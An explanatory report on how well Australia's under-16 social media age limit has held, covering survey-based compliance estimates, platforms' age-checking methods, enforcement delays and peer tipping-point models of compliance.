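# What makes people comply with technology restrictions, and what it means for controlling access to AI

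## What user-side restrictions are and how compliance is measured

A user-side restriction is a rule that limits who may use a technology, or when or where they may use it, without eliminating the technology itself. Examples include an age limit for social media accounts, a night-time curfew on online games for minors, the removal of an app from one country's app store, and a nationwide block on a website. Both governments and companies set such rules. For example, an AI developer may offer a model only to customers it has vetted.

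A ban on production removes the product for everyone. Once refineries stop making leaded petrol, drivers cannot buy it, whatever they think of the rule. A user-side restriction leaves the product available to everyone else, often in the same household, so it works only if someone can identify the restricted people and those people then stop using it. Estimates of how many stop depend heavily on what a survey counts and what it compares that count with.

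### Where the check sits and who pays for a breach

Restrictions on who may use a technology can be enforced in four places. Most often, the service itself enforces them, for example by asking for a birthdate or estimating age from a photo before someone can open an account. An app store can refuse to offer an app in a certain country or to children. Settings on a phone or console can lock a user out, which is how many parental controls work. Internet providers can block traffic to a service, as they did in Brazil during the 2024 national ban on the social network X. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (2026) studies that ban.

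Where a restriction is enforced determines what it can do. Internet providers don't know who is using a connection, so a network block affects adults and children alike. Users can also get around the block with a VPN (virtual private network), which hides their location by routing traffic through a server elsewhere. A platform can treat a 15-year-old differently from a 16-year-old, but only if it knows their ages. Device settings apply to a single phone, so they don't restrict what its owner does on other devices.

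A rule can restrict one person and punish another. Speed limits restrict and punish the same person, the driver. Governments enforce age limits on alcohol and tobacco at the shop counter. Online age limits can put the whole burden on the provider, as Australia's social media law does.

### Australia's under-16 law

Australia's parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act on 29 November 2024, and the age limit took effect on 10 December 2025. The Act requires certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts, but does not say which technology they must use. *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, a digest for members of parliament by Fraser and Griffiths, explains that the bill left it to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, to write guidelines on what counts as reasonable.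 The regulator has since told platforms that a self-declared age is not enough on its own and that they need stronger age assurance. Age assurance covers all methods of establishing a user's age, including self-declaration, estimates from a photo and identity documents.

The regulator lists ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and games such as Roblox fall outside the list. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of a two-year evaluation, describes the list as the regulator's own view. Unless the minister makes a rule, only a court can settle whether a service falls under the Act, so the list has less legal force than most news reports suggest.

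A platform that fails in its duty risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty. Parents cannot waive the limit, whereas a bill passed by France's National Assembly bars under-15s but provides for parental consent. In June 2026 the Australian government announced a plan to double the maximum fine to A$99 million (Prime Minister of Australia, *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*). A Senate committee backed the government's bill in August, and the Australian Human Rights Commission warned that the bill's powers to demand documents could reach parents and children (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). In November parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, a separate and much broader law under which companies that fail to reduce foreseeable harm risk fines of up to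 5% of global revenue (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*).

Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Bans Fail* that this design makes it harder for a teenager to hold an account that a platform can detect as underage. For teenagers willing to get round the rule, carrying on is about as easy as before, because nobody punishes the user and the Act does not reach the device. A 15-year-old whose account disappears can typically open another.

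### Accounts, use and time

News reports on the Australian law often confuse holding an account, using the service, and time spent on it. The law requires platforms to prevent account holding, but it allows use without an account, and anyone can watch or read a good deal on some of these platforms without logging in. Time spent probably comes closest to what worries parents, and it can fall even if the number of account holders and users stays the same.

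The outcomes changed by different amounts. In the regulator's survey of children aged 10 to 15, the share with an account on a restricted platform fell by about ten percentage points in the first three months. Use of social media fell by five, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents over a similar period and measured how often and how long they used social media. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, the share who used it every day fell from 78% to 69%. Their average time per day fell from 3.40 to 3.13 on a scale from 0 (no use) to 6 (five hours or more), a drop of about a quarter of a step, which does not convert neatly into minutes.

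Two other figures need the same care. The government said in June that platforms had removed more than 5 million under-16 accounts (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). One child can hold several accounts and replace a lost one, so this is not a count of children who stopped using the platforms. *Australia's social media ban* (2026), from the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, reports that 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who had an account before the ban still have an active one. That figure leaves out children who never signed up. Bursztyn and colleagues cite it as being in line with their own estimate that 63.8% of banned teenagers still use the platforms. But their estimate covers past-week use among all 14- and 15-year-olds, so the similarity confirms very little.

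### Compliance, unchecked use and evasion

Compliance here means the share of restricted people who stop using the technology because of the restriction, measured against what they would otherwise have done. The term fits Australian children only loosely because, as the eSafety Commissioner notes, neither they nor their parents have legal obligations under the rule. The Commissioner prefers "adherence".

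People who keep using a technology despite a restriction fall into two groups. Unchecked use is continued use by someone the provider never checked. Evasion is continued use through a deliberate workaround, such as a false birthdate, a borrowed account or a VPN. A provider can end unchecked use by starting to check, but to stop evasion it needs a better check, which users may also get around. Both were common in Australia, where half of the children who still had accounts told the regulator that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had listed themselves as 16 or over.

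Surveys do not always distinguish the two. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked teenagers which ways "around" the ban they knew of, the options included a VPN and a fake birthdate, but also keeping an account from before the ban, which is unchecked use, and browsing without logging in, which the law permits. Some cases are also hard to classify. A child who entered a false birthdate at the age of ten, years before the Act, may now pass as an adult without having done anything in response to the new rule.

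### The formula and its comparison group

Let *u* be the share of restricted people who still use the technology, and *e* the share who would be using it if the rule did not exist. Then

compliance = 1 − *u* / *e*

The formula divides by *e* to give the fraction of would-be users the rule has stopped, because a teenager who never wanted an account is not complying with anything. Since *u* includes both unchecked use and evasion, the formula measures how many people carried on but not how they did so.

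In March and April 2026, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 through an online panel of students. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week. Nobody can observe *e* directly, so the team estimated it from use among the 16- to 18-year-olds, whom the ban does not cover. Of these, 87.1% had used one of the platforms in the past week, so compliance is 1 − 63.8/87.1, or about 27%. Bursztyn runs a company that develops digital wellness tools, Duckworth advises it, and both hold equity in it. The paper states that the company had no part in the research.

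The weak point of the 27% estimate is its assumption that, without the ban, 14- and 15-year-olds would have used the platforms at the same rate as older, unbanned Australians. Use in the older group rises with age, from 81% at 16 to 91% at 18, so the group's average may overstate what the younger teenagers would have done. If it does, 27% is too high. The study also includes a comparison with American 14- and 15-year-olds, who match in age but not country. Of these, 97.5% had used one of the platforms, which pushes the estimate up.

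| Comparison group | Expected use without the rule | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Australians aged 16 only | 81% | 21% |
| Australians aged 16–18 | 87.1% | 27% |
| Americans aged 14–15 | 97.5% | 35% |

The top row applies the team's formula to its figure for 16-year-olds, and the other two rows are the team's own estimates. Chance adds to the spread, because the banned group had only 228 respondents and the older group 279. Even if the panel were a random sample, the margin of error on the middle figure would be about eight points either way.

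The April figure is also out of date. When the team went back in June, it found past-week use among 14- and 15-year-olds at 92% and compliance at 6%, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. The compliance rate depends heavily on the denominator, the share of teenagers expected to use social media without the ban. With April's denominator of 87.1%, June's compliance would be negative. A rate of 6% requires an expected use of about 98%, close to the American level. A policy brief also titled *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) draws on a larger spring sample of roughly two thousand teenagers. It puts use at about three-quarters and compliance at about 25%, which again requires that nearly every teenager would have been a user. Compliance still seems to have fallen. The revised paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and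 colleagues, 2026), puts it at about 25% in April and about 5% two months later, and it also fell sharply among the 93 teenagers who answered both times.

Barnes and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it, instead of taking a comparison rate from older teenagers or people in other countries. They reasoned that someone a few weeks short of 16 differs little from someone a few weeks past it, except in how the law treats them. They found no sign of a jump in daily use or time spent at the sixteenth birthday. But they had planned the sample to detect a gap in daily use as large as 45 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The method also describes only people close to 16, who may be the least inclined to quit because they have only a few weeks to wait.

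### Whether teenagers tell the truth

Every rate of use so far relies on young people's own reports. Some may deny using a banned platform because they think it is an offence, while others misremember the week or are unsure which platforms the ban covers. Recruitment also matters. Barnes and colleagues reached families largely through parents, partly with advertisements on social media, and found that more than 85% of under-16s were using restricted platforms about three months into the ban. Bursztyn and colleagues found a rate of 63.8% in much the same weeks. The two studies covered different ages and asked different questions, but a gap of that size is a reason to treat any single figure as approximate.

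Bursztyn and colleagues tested for one of these problems, deliberate denial, with a randomised-response question. The respondent rolls a die in private. On a 1 the instruction is to answer "yes" whatever the truth, on a 6 to answer "no", and on anything from 2 to 5 to answer honestly. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about the individual, who may just have rolled a 1. For the group, chance is predictable. One sixth of all answers are forced to "yes" and four sixths are honest, so if *y* is the share who say "yes", the true rate of use is

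(*y* − 1/6) / (4/6)

The result was 64.5%, compared with 63.8% from the direct question. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that teenagers were not hiding their use, which makes sense since the law does not punish them for it.

The check is weaker than the near-perfect match suggests. The die adds noise, and the estimate for a group of about 228 could be off by nine or ten points by chance, so the test would detect widespread lying but not a little of it. It also fails if people misunderstand the instructions, a risk the team acknowledges. For example, if every respondent ignored the die and answered honestly, the correction would turn a true 63.8% into about 71%. The method also does not correct for poor memory or an unrepresentative panel. The regulator plans to add smartphone tracking data, which would not rely on self-reports, to its evaluation.

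### Three explanations to compare

Researchers who broadly agree that compliance in Australia is low disagree about why. One explanation is that people carry on mainly because nobody stops them, so compliance should rise once providers find out who their users are. The eSafety Commissioner leans towards this view and blames the platforms' poor age assurance. A second explanation, from Bursztyn and colleagues, is that each person's choice depends on how many friends have left, so a check that removes a few members of a class will not keep them away for long. A third is that compliance depends on how badly people want the product, whether something else would do instead, what they would personally lose by breaking the rule and whether they think the rule is fair. If so, a strict check on something people badly want will produce a good deal of evasion, even among those whose friends have already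 quit.

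## How strict checks decide whether a restriction holds

The eSafety Commissioner attributes Australia's low compliance mainly to failures by the platforms. The age limit places the obligation on companies, not children, so a 14-year-old is unaffected until a company works out her age and closes her account. In the first months, many companies never asked users their age. If that is why so many children stayed, Australia's experience is poor evidence of how determined teenagers are to get around a restriction, because many of them faced no obstacle.

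A British precedent supports the Commissioner's view. After Britain required pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, access to those sites fell by 30–50%. Barnes and colleagues contrast this result with Australia's. The fall probably overstates how many people stopped, because VPN subscriptions in Britain also surged, in some cases by more than 1,000%, and someone who connects through another country may still visit the sites without being counted in the British figures. Still, the checks changed whether many people visited the sites, or at least how they reached them.

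### The regulator's survey

The Commissioner's office, known as eSafety, surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each in November and December 2025, just before the limit took effect. It surveyed 1,021 of these families again in March and April 2026. Its main comparison covers the 803 children who were still under 16 by then, and it includes only families who answered both times, so a change in who responded cannot explain the results. But the survey has no comparison group of children outside the law's reach, so it can't separate the law's effect from other changes over those months. For example, the children were a few months older, which normally raises use.

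The share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. If both shares would have stayed the same without the restriction, compliance is about 20% for accounts (1 − 42.1/52.4) but only about 5% for use (1 − 81.5/85.9).

The gap between those two rates comes partly from the law itself, which lets children watch or read without logging in. The figures for the five biggest platforms show how much this matters. All are percentages of the 803 children and cover the past four weeks.

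| Platform | Had an account, before | Had an account, after | Used it, before | Used it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2 | 23.3 | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| TikTok | 28.2 | 21.7 | 35.8 | 34.6 |
| Snapchat | 28.6 | 23.3 | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Instagram | 21.6 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Facebook | 12.4 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 17.2 |

About half of all the children watched YouTube without an account of their own. Even perfect age checks at sign-up would not affect them, so the share of children with an account is a better test of the checks than the 81.5% figure. Snapchat is hard to use without an account, and it was the only platform where the eSafety Commissioner found a statistically significant fall in use. On TikTok, the share of children with an account fell by more than six percentage points, while the share using it fell by about one.

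The survey also followed individual children. About 13% had an account before the limit but not three months later. Most of them kept using the platforms without one, and only 3% of the whole sample lost their accounts and stopped. Another 37% had an account both times, about seven in ten of those who started with one. The regulator had already reported the same share in March, from a survey of parents. Some news reports, including ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), apply the seven in ten figure to all under-16s, which makes the law look weaker than it was.

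### Why children kept their accounts

The regulator asked the 357 children who still had an account how that had come about. They could choose more than one answer.

| Reason | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% | Unchecked use |
| Account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% | False birthdate, old or new |
| Platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% | Mistaken check |
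| Got round the check another way, such as with make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% | Evasion |
| A parent helped them get round it | 10.9% | Evasion |
| Opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | Evasion |
| Used a VPN | 7.4% | Evasion |
| A parent reported the account but the platform left it up | 4.1% | Platform did not act |
| Appealed against removal and won | 2.5% | Mistaken check |

The rough classification in the third column is not the regulator's. The regulator thinks the main cause is that platforms did not act. The same two answers were the most common on each of the five biggest platforms. Among children with accounts, 48.7% on YouTube and 28.2% on Facebook said the platform had never asked their age. On Facebook, a false age was the more common reason.

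These answers are good evidence that platforms were not checking, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they did, because the question covered only what had happened. The regulator suggests that VPNs and parental help were uncommon because children had little need of them. That is plausible, but stricter checks would create the need, so the low figures don't show that evasion would stay low under such checks.

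The sample also excludes children whose accounts a platform had closed for good, so it describes those who got past the restriction. For instance, the 18.2% who said a check got their age wrong does not give the checks' error rate, because the total leaves out children whom a check correctly identified.

### How platforms work out a user's age

With self-declaration, the cheapest form of age assurance, users type in their own birthdate. This stops honest children and anyone who doesn't know which answer to give. It is as accurate near the cut-off age as far from it, because a 12-year-old can type a false year as easily as a 15-year-old.

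Platforms can also infer age from what people do. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses AI to search posts, comments, bios and captions for clues such as birthday celebrations or mentions of a school grade (Meta, 2026). Users don't have to do anything, so a company can check existing accounts this way. The method works badly on people who post little, and it can confuse a child with a parent who writes about that child's school. These clues are also far better at separating a 10-year-old from an adult than a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, who may be in the same class.

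Facial age estimation software compares a selfie with patterns it has learned from faces of known age. It gives an estimate or a range, and teenagers of the same age can look years apart. Identity documents give an exact birthdate, so people near the age limit are no harder to classify. Errors occur when someone presents another person's document, and some people who are old enough don't have one.

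Apps can also get a user's age from the device. In November 2026 Meta began using a signal from Apple in Australia. A parent who sets up a teenager's phone can have the app store confirm the child's age range, and Apple then passes that range to the developer whenever the teenager downloads an app. Meta wants app stores to be required to provide such a signal, arguing that a single check is more private and more consistent than dozens. That requirement would also move much of the work to Apple and Google. For now the signal is optional for everyone involved, and its accuracy depends on what the parent entered.

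Shortly before Australia's under-16 limit took effect, Meta warned that its age checks had a "significant" margin of error at 16 and that it expected to make mistakes in both directions (Bloomberg's *Meta Warns of Compliance Errors as Australian Under-16 Ban Nears* (2025)). An example with invented numbers shows why ages near the cut-off are the hardest to judge. Suppose a face-estimation system is right on average, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. A child of 15 and a half passes a cut-off of 16 about 40% of the time, because an overestimate of six months is enough. A child of 13 and a half passes about 11% of the time. The system also turns away about 40% of people who are 16 and a half and entitled to an account.

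The platform could require an estimated age of 18 instead. The 15-and-a-half-year-old would then pass only 11% of the time, but 77% of 16-and-a-half-year-olds would fail and have to prove their age in some other way. Better software narrows the bell curve, which reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it, so a platform that worries about annoying its legitimate users has a reason to set a lenient threshold.

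Retries let many more underage children through. If every attempt were independent, three attempts would get nearly 80% of 15-and-a-half-year-olds past a cut-off of 16, and more than a quarter of 13-and-a-half-year-olds. The real increase would be smaller, because a child who looks young tends to look young in every photo.

The regulator's March 2026 compliance update, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), lists cases in which under-16s could repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over. It also found that messages on some platforms had encouraged children to try a check after they had declared an age under 16, so the check could replace a correct age with a wrong one. Bloomberg's *Meta, TikTok Flagged for Potential Breaches of Australia Ban* (2026) adds that the regulator saw too few safeguards against children opening new accounts. In the update, the regulator also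 credited the platforms with large-scale removals and with making it easier to find where to report an underage user, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*.

### Just under and just over 16

In a study published in the *BMJ* in June 2026, Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the law without relying on teenagers' explanations. For their main estimate, they compared teenagers on either side of their sixteenth birthday.

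The method fits one line to the behaviour of people under 16 and another to the behaviour of people over 16, giving the most weight to those closest to their 16th birthday. Any gap between the two lines at age 16 is the estimated effect of the law.

The team found a gap in daily use of about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval running from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. That range is compatible both with a law that had no effect and with one that drove most 15-year-olds off social media. For time spent, the gap was 0.35 of a step on the seven-step scale, and zero was again well inside the interval.

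The study gives no support to the claim that the law worked and very little to the claim that it failed, mainly because its sample was small. The method uses only people near the age cut-off. The analysis of daily use included 49 teenagers below the cut-off and 38 above it, all within about seven and a half months of their sixteenth birthday. The analysis of time spent included 135 people.

The timing may also blur the comparison, because the law had affected people just above the age line too. The researchers sorted people by their age at follow-up, so someone who had turned 16 a month earlier was still 15 when platforms carried out their mass removals in December. That person may have lost an account and then got it back, or not bothered.

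A cruder comparison from the same study gives weak evidence that the law had some effect, which the study's main test could not have detected. Daily use fell by nine points among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose by nine, from 80% to 89%, among those aged 16 and over, a difference of 18 points in the intended direction. But the older group had only about a hundred people, so a handful of different answers would move the result by several points, and habits may develop differently at 16 than at 14.

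### Five million removals

The companies' own figures seem to give a very different picture of Australia's social media ban for under-16s. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by March. Meta took down 544,052 accounts between 4 and 11 December, 330,639 of them on Instagram (MIA's *Meta takes down 540,000 accounts due to Australian social media ban* (2026)).

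By a rough estimate from the regulator's survey, every 100 children aged 10 to 15 had about 136 accounts in active use before the limit and about 110 three months later, counting a child with accounts on both TikTok and Snapchat as having two. Australia has roughly two million children of that age, so their active accounts fell by about half a million, from 2.7 million to 2.2 million. During that period, the platforms reported acting against five million accounts.

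Both can be true, because the companies count removals and the survey counts what is left. Besides the spare and replacement accounts that inflate the total, some of the removed accounts were probably dormant. Companies count the accounts they believe to be underage, so others will have belonged to children under 10 or to adults the system misjudged. The removals are real, but a company could double its count without reducing the number of children on its service.

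Meta's later figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), Meta had removed just over 750,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by the end of June and reported a total of 1,536,000 on 6 December. It removed more accounts in those last few months than in the whole period before. Meta credits AI detection, easier reporting and stronger blocks on re-registration. If that is right, many underage accounts were still there to be found in the first half of the year, as the regulator had complained. Alternatively, the same children may have kept opening new accounts. A count of distinct children would help to settle this, but to protect its investigations, eSafety has declined to publish the specific figures it obtains through its legal powers.

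### What happened when children did meet a check

Missing checks don't fully explain why children still use restricted platforms. Barnes and colleagues found that more than 86% of under-16s had used a restricted platform in the past week, and 66% of those users had encountered some form of age verification.

That 66% is a share of the children who were still using the platforms, so it doesn't directly show how many a check had stopped, but it does set an upper limit. Of every 100 under-16s in the study, about 86 had used a restricted platform that week and 14 had not. About 57 of the 86 had met a check. If checks had stopped all 14 of the non-users, they would have stopped 14 of the 71 children who met one, or about a fifth. The true share is lower, because some of the 14 were never users.

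This counts against the idea that asking is enough, but much less against the idea that strict checks work, because few of these checks were strict. The most common was self-declared age, which 24–39% of under-16s reported. The regulator had already told platforms that this was inadequate on its own. Between 13% and 27% had uploaded a selfie. A child who faced a check on one platform could also use another, and some of the continued use was legal, logged-out use.

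The workarounds children described in the same survey suggest where a better check would fall short. Few used VPNs (2–3%), while more used fake accounts (15–19%) or someone else's account (9–29%). Good age estimation should catch many of the false birthdates. It would do little about a child using an adult sister's account unless the platform kept checking who was holding the phone.

Timing is another difficulty for the regulator's view. Bursztyn and colleagues found that compliance fell between April and June, while platforms were still removing accounts. eSafety said in July that it had seen some improvements since March. So use appears to have recovered while checking, if anything, got slightly better. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions data published in August that put the fall in teenagers' TikTok use at one percentage point. But the improvements were small by the regulator's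 own account, and Meta's largest wave of removals came after June, too late to affect any of these surveys.

The regulator collected its six-month survey in June and July and scheduled the twelve-month one for November and December 2026, and Barnes and colleagues planned their own twelve-month follow-up for December. These later rounds are a better test of the regulator's explanation than any data from the spring. If platforms have tightened their checks substantially and the share of children with accounts has barely changed, that explanation will be hard to defend. Its defenders could still say the checks were not strict enough, so the evidence from China and South Korea is useful, because both countries tied young people's gaming to far stricter identity checks.

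### Enforcement so far

The threat of a fine is supposed to make platforms check users' ages, but no platform was fined in the first year. In March 2026 the regulator said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and expected to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year (Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026)), but the investigations were still under way in July. On 20 October Communications Minister Anika Wells told Bloomberg that she expected the regulator to take the five services to the Federal Court, but no case had yet reached it. The investigation was still running in early December (Smalley's *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16* (2026)).

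Part of the delay comes from what the regulator has to prove. The Act asks only for "reasonable steps", so showing that hundreds of thousands of children still have accounts is not enough. The court would have to look at which measures each company had available, how well they worked, what they cost and which of them the company used. A company may use Meta's argument that reliable checks belong in the app store to say that the best measure was outside its control. Allowing repeated attempts at a selfie check is harder to defend, because a company can limit them cheaply and without Apple's help.

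Australia's regulator, eSafety, can now demand internal documents and question current and former employees, and the maximum fine has doubled to A$109.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The new maximum is higher than the A$99 million announced in June, probably because Australian law sets such fines in units whose dollar value rises over time. It is exactly double the A$54.6 million that eSafety gave in mid-2026 as the maximum under its related industry codes.

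The law itself is also being challenged in the High Court, Australia's highest, which heard two cases on 3 and 4 November. The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, argues that the age limit breaches the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit objects on grounds of privacy and political expression, and also disputes that it belongs on the list of restricted platforms. The government's lawyer called the limit modest and justified. Press reports from early December mention no judgment. If the court strikes the law down, the age limit will end before any platform has had to show a judge that its checks were good enough.

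## How peers decide whether a restriction holds

When a platform closes a 14-year-old's account, her friends' accounts often stay open. They keep chatting and making weekend plans without her, and she may only need to enter a different birthdate to rejoin them. In work first published in April 2026, Bursztyn and colleagues argue that modest improvements in age checks will change little while her friends are still on the platform. They think a restriction on a social product lasts only if compliance passes a tipping point, a level above which compliance grows by itself and below which it shrinks.

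### The cost of leaving alone

A product has a network effect if its value to each user rises as more of the people they know use it. A messaging app becomes less useful when a friend deletes it, but a solitaire game does not. Someone who quits a social platform therefore loses more when everyone else stays. In a newspaper op-ed, Bursztyn and Sunstein write that a teenager who quits often finds she is the only one missing from the chat where her friends make plans.

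The team's spring survey partly supports this account. Among teenagers still using the platforms, 42% said their friends were still there and 27% mentioned a fear of missing out. Those who had stopped were more likely to say they felt bored and found it hard to keep up with friends, although they also reported less pressure to check their phones and more time with family and friends. But only 52% of continuing users gave any social reason. The other options included entertainment, habit and following creators, and a teenager who watches videos alone out of habit has little reason to stop because her friends do.

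Network effects can also keep people on a product they would rather be rid of. Sunstein's *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law* describes goods that people spend money or time on but would wish out of existence if they could. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Would social media ban for children work here?*, he says that many American college students would push a button to remove TikTok or Instagram from their community, but will use them for as long as they exist. A ban helps people in that position because each of them wants to leave if the others do, and the law can get everyone out at once.

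It is less clear that many younger teenagers are in that position. In a Gallup survey that Duckworth worked on, 72.5% of American parents said they would prefer their child to live in a world without social media, but only 31.9% of the teenagers wanted that for themselves. If Australian teenagers feel the same way, the ban helps perhaps a third of them do something they already wanted to do and takes away something the rest like.

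Australia's law also did not get all under-16s off social media at once. Four months after it took effect, 64% of the 14- and 15-year-olds in the team's survey had not had an account removed.

### From neighbourhoods and riots to thresholds

The idea of a tipping point in social behaviour owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling, who modelled how American neighbourhoods become segregated (Schelling, 1971). In his model, each household tolerates neighbours of another race up to some ratio and moves out beyond it. Each departure worsens the ratio for those who remain, so a few more leave. One group can end up gone even if everyone there would have accepted the original mix. Schelling noticed that the result is the same if people prefer a mixed neighbourhood but dislike being a small minority.

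A neighbourhood in this model can have several stable outcomes. Schelling wrote that moving from one to another often takes a large shock or concerted action. In one of his examples, an area occupied by one group would become stably mixed only if more than a quarter of the other group moved in together. If they came one household at a time, the first arrivals would leave.

Two years later, Schelling (1973) applied similar reasoning to rules in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. It quotes a hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so "because the other guys don't". The player added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Supporters of a social media ban hope for the same response. But Schelling warned that it matters whether people can observe each other's choices, and it is harder to see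 whether a classmate still has TikTok than whether a player is wearing a helmet.

The 1973 model assumes that everyone is alike. The sociologist Mark Granovetter dropped that assumption in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defines a person's threshold as the share of a group who must do something before that person will do it too, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was riots, but he meant the model to cover many either-or decisions, such as whether to walk out of a boring lecture when nobody else has left yet. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces a version of the model back to a 1954 paper on voting by Herbert Simon.

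Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, nobody joins the first. A newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

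So Australia's 27% compliance rate is weak evidence of how most teenagers there feel about the law. A very similar group with a few more teenagers willing to go first might have had a very different rate.

### The model step by step

Bursztyn and colleagues apply Granovetter's model to leaving a platform. Let *x* be the share of peers who comply. A teenager *i* gets a benefit *g*ᵢ(*x*) from complying in company, which rises with *x*, and pays a personal cost *θ*ᵢ. The cost is what the platform is worth to her apart from her friends, minus the trouble of evading the rule and any guilt she would feel about it. She complies when

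*g*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *θ*ᵢ

Her compliance threshold, the share of peers who must comply before she will, is the value of *x* at which the two sides are equal.

The individual thresholds together determine *F*(*x*), the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower and who are therefore willing to comply when a share *x* of their peers do. Compliance rises when *F*(*x*) exceeds *x*, because more people are willing to comply than currently do. It falls when *F*(*x*) is below *x*, because some of those complying have thresholds above *x*. It settles where *F*(*x*) = *x*.

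In an invented group of ten teenagers, four have thresholds of 0%, 20%, 40% and 50%, and the other six have a threshold of 70%. Each row of the table shows the share complying now and the number of teenagers whose threshold that share meets.

| Complying now | Teenagers whose threshold is met | Complying next |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Those at 0%, 20%, 40% and 50% | 40% |
| 40% | Those at 0%, 20% and 40% | 30% |
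| 30% | Those at 0% and 20% | 20% |
| 20% | Those at 0% and 20% | 20% |
| 70% | All ten | 100% |

If six of the ten comply at first, the group unravels to two. If seven do, everyone ends up complying. The tipping point is 70%, and one teenager makes the difference. (The shares count the whole group, including the person deciding. This matters in a group of ten but not in a large population.)

The average threshold in this group is 53%, yet compliance breaks down when it starts at 60%. The tipping point depends on how the thresholds are spread out, so a survey that reports only the average isn't enough to locate it.

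How quickly a platform enforces a restriction also matters. Suppose the group has settled at 20% compliance and the platform closes one more teenager's account. Compliance rises to 30%, but the teenager sees that too few others have left and opens a new account. The platform can repeat this every month, and compliance will keep falling back to 20%. If it closes five accounts on the same day, compliance reaches 70% and nobody wants to come back.

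In the model, strict checks also lower *θ*, because they make evasion more trouble. Suppose a better check reduces the threshold of the six most reluctant teenagers from 70% to 50%. A group that starts at 60% compliance now rises to 100% instead of falling to 20%. The regulator's explanation and the peer explanation can therefore both be right. They differ on whether checks can realistically lower thresholds far enough, and Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that much stricter age verification could overturn their forecast.

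### What Australian teenagers said they would need

To measure real thresholds, the team surveyed 328 Australians aged 13 to 18 in April 2026. It first asked them how many out of every 100 people their age had stopped using social media because of the ban. The 14- and 15-year-olds guessed 30 on average, close to the 27% the team had estimated from its main survey.

The team then asked how many people out of 100 would need to stop using social media for the respondent to stop too. It randomly assigned teenagers to consider people their age in general, people in their school grade, or people their age at their school. Everyone also answered for "a typical person your age". These are the results for the teenagers under the age limit.

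| Whose threshold, and which peers | Respondents | Mean threshold | Median threshold | Predicted stable compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, people their age | 43 | 62% | 75% | 28% |
| Own, students in their grade | 40 | 63% | 70% | 15% |
| Own, people their age at their school | 46 | 63% | 80% | 26% |
| A typical person's, people their age | 129 | 68% | 80% | 16% |

On average, teenagers say that about two-thirds of their peers would have to stop. The last column shows where *F*(*x*) = *x* for each set of answers. The team's headline prediction, that compliance will settle at about 15%, comes from the question about a typical person, which everyone answered, so it depends on what teenagers think other teenagers would do. When teenagers answered for themselves, thinking of people their own age, the predicted level was 28%. That is almost exactly the compliance the team had found, so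 it would mean no further fall. But that row includes only 43 people, so it isn't conclusive either.

The prediction has also changed as Bursztyn and colleagues collected more data. In their first draft, with 239 respondents, they put the stable level of compliance at 18%. With 328 respondents it was 15%, or 9% if they included the 16- to 18-year-olds, whom the law does not restrict. In a policy brief dated June, they put it in the "low single digits". These changes are unsurprising, because a stable level of 15% means that roughly 20 of the 129 younger respondents gave a threshold of 15% or less, and a handful of different answers would shift it. The prediction that compliance would fall has held up better than the predicted level, since they found that compliance was down to about 5% by June.

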